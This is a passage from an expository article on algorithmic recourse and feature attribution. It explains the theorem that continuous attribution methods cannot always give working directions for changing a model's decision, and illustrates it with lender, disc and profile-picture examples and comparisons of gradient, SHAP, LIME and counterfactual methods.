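3. Between these values, both directions work. A continuous score has to pass through zero somewhere in this interval, and the person at that point gets no direction although two are available.

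The full proof uses a valley with a flat floor and straight sides, which a small ReLU network can compute exactly. For models with more features, the output varies in the same way along one line.

The jumps in earlier examples came from kinks, thresholds or the steps of a method. This one occurs even when the model is as smooth as x², which has derivatives of every order.

### The same conflict in the test function

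The theorem also applies to the lender who looks only at the larger income. Let the couple's reach be 0.10, which allows a $10,000 raise for one partner or about $7,100 for each. The path from (1.01, 0.90) through (1.01, 1.01) to (0.90, 1.01) consists of refused couples whose larger income is 1.01.

Each of these couples can get approved if one partner earns $9,000 more. At the start of the path this must be the first partner, and at the end it must be the second. Splitting the increase evenly doesn't work in between, because at (1.01, 1.01) it raises both incomes only to 1.081. The successful directions all lie within 26 degrees of raising only the first partner's income or only the second's. These two ranges don't overlap, so scores that help every couple must jump somewhere along the path.

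We can test the methods from earlier sections by moving a distance of 0.10 from P in the direction of their scores:

| Method | Scores at P | Larger income afterwards | Approved | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | 1.11 | yes | no |
| Nearest counterfactual | (0.09, 0) | 1.11 | yes | no |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | 1.11 | yes | yes |
| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.50) | 1.08 | no | yes |
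| SmoothGrad, s = 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 1.08 | no | yes |

Occlusion does not escape the theorem, because it fails at (1.01, 1.01), where its scores are (0, 0). Shapley values and SmoothGrad fail because their nearly equal scores spread the effort over both partners, while the lender rewards only the larger income.

### SmoothGrad at x = 0

The gradient of x² is 2x, and SmoothGrad's noise cancels out in the average, so its score is 2x at any noise width. At x = 0 the score is 0, although the person could raise the output by moving in either direction.

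In practice, SmoothGrad's failure at zero also affects people whose inputs are close to zero. SmoothGrad gives a correct direction at every other input, but at x = 0.01 the score is only 0.02, which many readers would take to mean that the feature hardly matters. This still counts as a success because the definition doesn't depend on the length of the scores.

### The profile pictures

Fokkema and colleagues also tested several methods on a model that checks profile pictures, an idea that came from van Erven's frustrating attempts to get a Dutch rail card. They made 53 greyscale pictures from a simple icon of a person. The model computes

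(average brightness of the person − average brightness of the background)²

and accepts the picture if the result is at least 5,961, which is a difference of about 77 grey levels.

They show heatmaps for two rejected pictures. The user could fix either one by darkening the background. For the first picture, the gradient methods (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) gave useful directions, and so did LIME with automatic segments. SHAP did not, and neither did LIME when its two segments were the person and the background.

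Every method failed on the second picture. LIME with two segments gave all pixels the same large positive score, SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and the others gave them all zero. Making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these maps helps the user.

The model is x² again, with the contrast in place of x. Its gradient is zero only when the person and the background are equally bright, as in the second picture, where x = 0. The theorem doesn't explain the two failures on the first picture, because it only implies that a continuous method fails somewhere. LIME's scores can jump because of its automatic segments, but LIME still failed on the second picture, so giving up continuity doesn't guarantee recourse. Two pictures of an icon can't show how often real users would encounter such failures.

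### When both properties are possible

Fokkema and colleagues proved that the nearest counterfactual is continuous and recourse sensitive if the model is continuous and the accepted region is convex. A convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Each input then has exactly one nearest accepted point, and the scores change by no more than the input does, measured in straight-line distance.

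Linear models meet this condition, and so does the lender who requires 1.10 from both partners. The lender who looks at the larger income does not, because (1.10, 0) and (0, 1.10) are both acceptable but their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), is not.

Whether the advice is continuous depends on the shape of the region the person wants to reach. In the disc model, people near the centre who want to get out can receive contradictory advice. People outside who want to get in receive continuous advice because the disc is convex.

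A second theorem covers goals that depend on the starting point, such as doubling the current output. For example, if f(x) = exp(b‖x‖), doubling the output means moving outwards by ln(2)/b. Fokkema and colleagues exclude the point 0 from the input space, which makes the nearest change unique and continuous everywhere. But the advice at every other point stays the same, so people at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) still get opposite advice, and the map from inputs to advice still has an infinite Lipschitz constant.

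### The exact condition for a single feature

For models with one feature, Fokkema and colleagues found exactly when a continuous, recourse-sensitive method exists. Let L be the inputs from which a move to the left works, R those from which a move to the right works, and O those where the person is already satisfied. We must assign every input in these sets to one option that works for it, and the assignment must meet two conditions:

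- The "left" and "right" groups are separated, which means that neither contains a point of the other or a point that the other comes arbitrarily close to.
- No input in either group belongs to the "stay" group or has "stay" inputs arbitrarily close to it.

In the example with x², where the person wants to raise the output by 0.5, L is everything up to 0.25 and R is everything from −0.25 upward. Together they cover the whole line, so the "left" and "right" groups must touch somewhere. If the person wants to raise the output by 1.5 instead, L ends at −0.25 and R begins at 0.25. Nobody in between can reach that goal, so the score can pass through zero there, and the continuous score 2x is recourse sensitive.

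The result extends to models with many features if people can change only one feature at a time. Each feature then has two groups, one for lowering it and one for raising it, and all the groups must be separated from one another.

This restriction can create a new conflict. In the disc with a reach of 0.1, a continuous method exists if people can change both features together. If they can change only one, a person at (0.95, 0) must raise x1 and a person at (0, 0.95) must raise x2. Everyone on the arc between them can also leave the disc by changing one feature, so the advice must jump from x1 to x2 somewhere along the arc.

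### Accepting jumps at rare points

One response is to use the nearest counterfactual and tolerate its jumps. The jumps occur only at inputs where two or more accepted points tie for nearest, and Paul Erdős proved in 1945 that the set of such inputs has measure zero. If inputs come from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing one from this set is therefore zero.

Fokkema and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because everyone close to such a point has a neighbour who gets very different advice. For the lender who looks at the larger income, the advice jumps where both partners earn the same. If incomes are independent and spread evenly up to $110,000, about 1.8% of couples have incomes within $1,000 of each other. Recorded incomes are rounded, so exact ties also occur.

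*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) treats such instability as unfairness between similar individuals. However, the amount of change required does not jump. Leofante and Potyka (2023) proved in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* that the distances from two inputs to their nearest counterfactuals differ by at most the distance between the inputs. The advice to the couples at P and Q concerns different partners, but both couples need $9,000 more.

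So the jump is unfair only if the two options differ in a way that the distance doesn't measure. For instance, if the second partner can't work more hours, only the advice at P is useful. The better fix is then to measure how hard each change actually is for the couple, which may also move the jump.

### Simpler models and more abstract features

Fokkema and colleagues consider it unworkable for a developer to use only models for which the nearest accepted point is always unique, such as linear ones, because adding a single quadratic feature can create more than one nearest point.

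It may be more practical to describe the advice in different terms. The disc model can also use the function x1² + x2² − 1, which is linear in the squares of the features. If the explanation gives scores to x1, x2, x1² and x2², the scores

(−x1·f, −x2·f, −f, −f)

change continuously. At the centre they are (0, 0, 1, 1), which means "increase the squares". The person can do that by moving in any direction. For the profile picture, the equivalent advice is to increase the contrast, which is good advice even when the contrast is zero.

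This works by letting the person choose the direction. It depends on finding abstract features that people understand, which a large neural network may not have.

### Returning a set of options

An explanation could also list several changes that work. Continuity then needs a definition for sets. One definition uses the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every option in each set is close to some option in the other. Another is hemi-continuity, under which a small change in the input can't make the set suddenly grow, shrink or move elsewhere.

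Leofante and Potyka's version of this idea returns every counterfactual that is at most ε farther away than the nearest one. For the lender who looks at the larger income, with ε = 0.03, the lists at P and Q both include a raise for either partner. They proved that the nearest counterfactual for one input is also on the list for every input of the same class within ε/2 of that input.

Even this list can jump. At (1.01, 0.98), the nearest option requires a change of 0.09, and a raise for the second partner requires 0.12, exactly the limit. If the second partner earns one dollar less, that raise and every option near it drop off the list. But the couple loses only an option that required a change $3,000 larger than the best one, which is a much smaller problem than having the best option replaced with a different one. A list of the whole accepted region would never jump, but it would be the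 same for everybody.

With continuous features, the full list is usually infinite. Leofante and Potyka therefore select a few examples from the training data:

1. They find the nearest examples that the model puts in the other class.
2. They keep those that lie in sufficiently different directions from the person.
3. They move each one towards the person until it is just past the decision boundary.

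They compared this method with DiCE, a standard program for generating diverse counterfactuals, using neural networks trained on five datasets and at most five options per person. On a diabetes dataset, a small random change to the input moved their method's set of counterfactuals by 0.09 on average and DiCE's by 0.18. On a dataset of news articles, the figures were 0.21 and 0.61. Their method took 0.3 seconds or less on these datasets, while DiCE took more than a minute.

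Part of the gain in stability comes from scale. On the diabetes data, their method's options were about half as far from the person as DiCE's (0.52 against 1.06), and relative to that distance the two methods were equally stable. On the news data, their method was still more stable on this average measure.

Two other methods return more than a single point, for different reasons. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) returns a region in which every point works, so people still succeed even if they don't follow the advice exactly. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) builds a probability distribution over options for each person. This distribution could in principle change continuously where a single recommendation can't, by gradually shifting probability from one partner's raise to the other's.

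### Whether recourse should come first

Fokkema and colleagues argue that a method meant to provide recourse should give up continuity rather than useful advice, while still avoiding unnecessary jumps. This is convincing for a refused loan applicant, who gains little from stable advice that doesn't work.

However, the priority has a drawback for the lender. Research summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that offering recourse can lower a model's accuracy. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) object on ethical grounds and argue that recourse explanations have their own conceptual pitfalls.

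A more basic objection is that most attribution methods were not meant to give directions. In the dissertation *Mathematical foundations of explainable AI and advances in bandit optimisation* (2026), Fokkema acknowledges that the meaning of "importance" is often ambiguous and presents directions as "one interpretation".

Integrated Gradients can account for a model's output correctly and still give bad advice on how to change it. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score at x = 2 is −0.98, which equals the change in output from the baseline to the input. Suppose a person at x = 2 can change x by at most 1 and wants to halve the output. Moving right by 0.17 is enough, but the negative score suggests moving left, and moving left by 1 makes the output about 20 times as large. Reversing the sign fixes the advice at x = 2 but makes it wrong at x = −2, where the score is also −0.98. The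 theorem is therefore no reason to reject Integrated Gradients as a way of dividing credit.

Even a correct reason for a decision can be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examined refusals under seven systems of rules, some of them for public benefits. In six of the seven, when a refusal had several reasons, fixing one correctly stated reason failed to reverse it at least 96% of the time. The lender who requires 1.10 from both partners is a simple example. At P, the first partner does earn too little, but a raise for that partner alone would not change the decision.

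People also need to know how far to move in the recommended direction. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) studies the simplest rule, which moves along the gradient as far as a straight-line extrapolation requires. Suppose two people both have an output of −1 and a slope of 1, and need to reach 0. Under this rule, both move a distance of 1. If the output curves upwards with a second derivative of 0.4, a distance of 0.85 is enough, but if it curves downwards by the same amount, the person needs 1.38. Any rule that uses only the output and the gradient gives both people the same distance, so it either leaves the second person refused or moves the first at least 0.53 too far. Checking the model's output at more points along the line solves this problem, but it doesn't remove the jumps in direction.

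A straight-line move through the input space is an idealisation, since changing one feature often changes others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives an example in which the same action succeeds under one causal model and fails under another for a person with the same recorded features. The attribution scores don't show which case applies.

Some people want to challenge a decision instead of adapting to it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes using counterfactuals to find violations of the rule that similar people should get similar decisions. For a rejected 17-year-old loan applicant, the most informative comparison may be an otherwise identical 18-year-old whom the lender approved. The applicant can't change their age, so a method designed for recourse might leave out this comparison.
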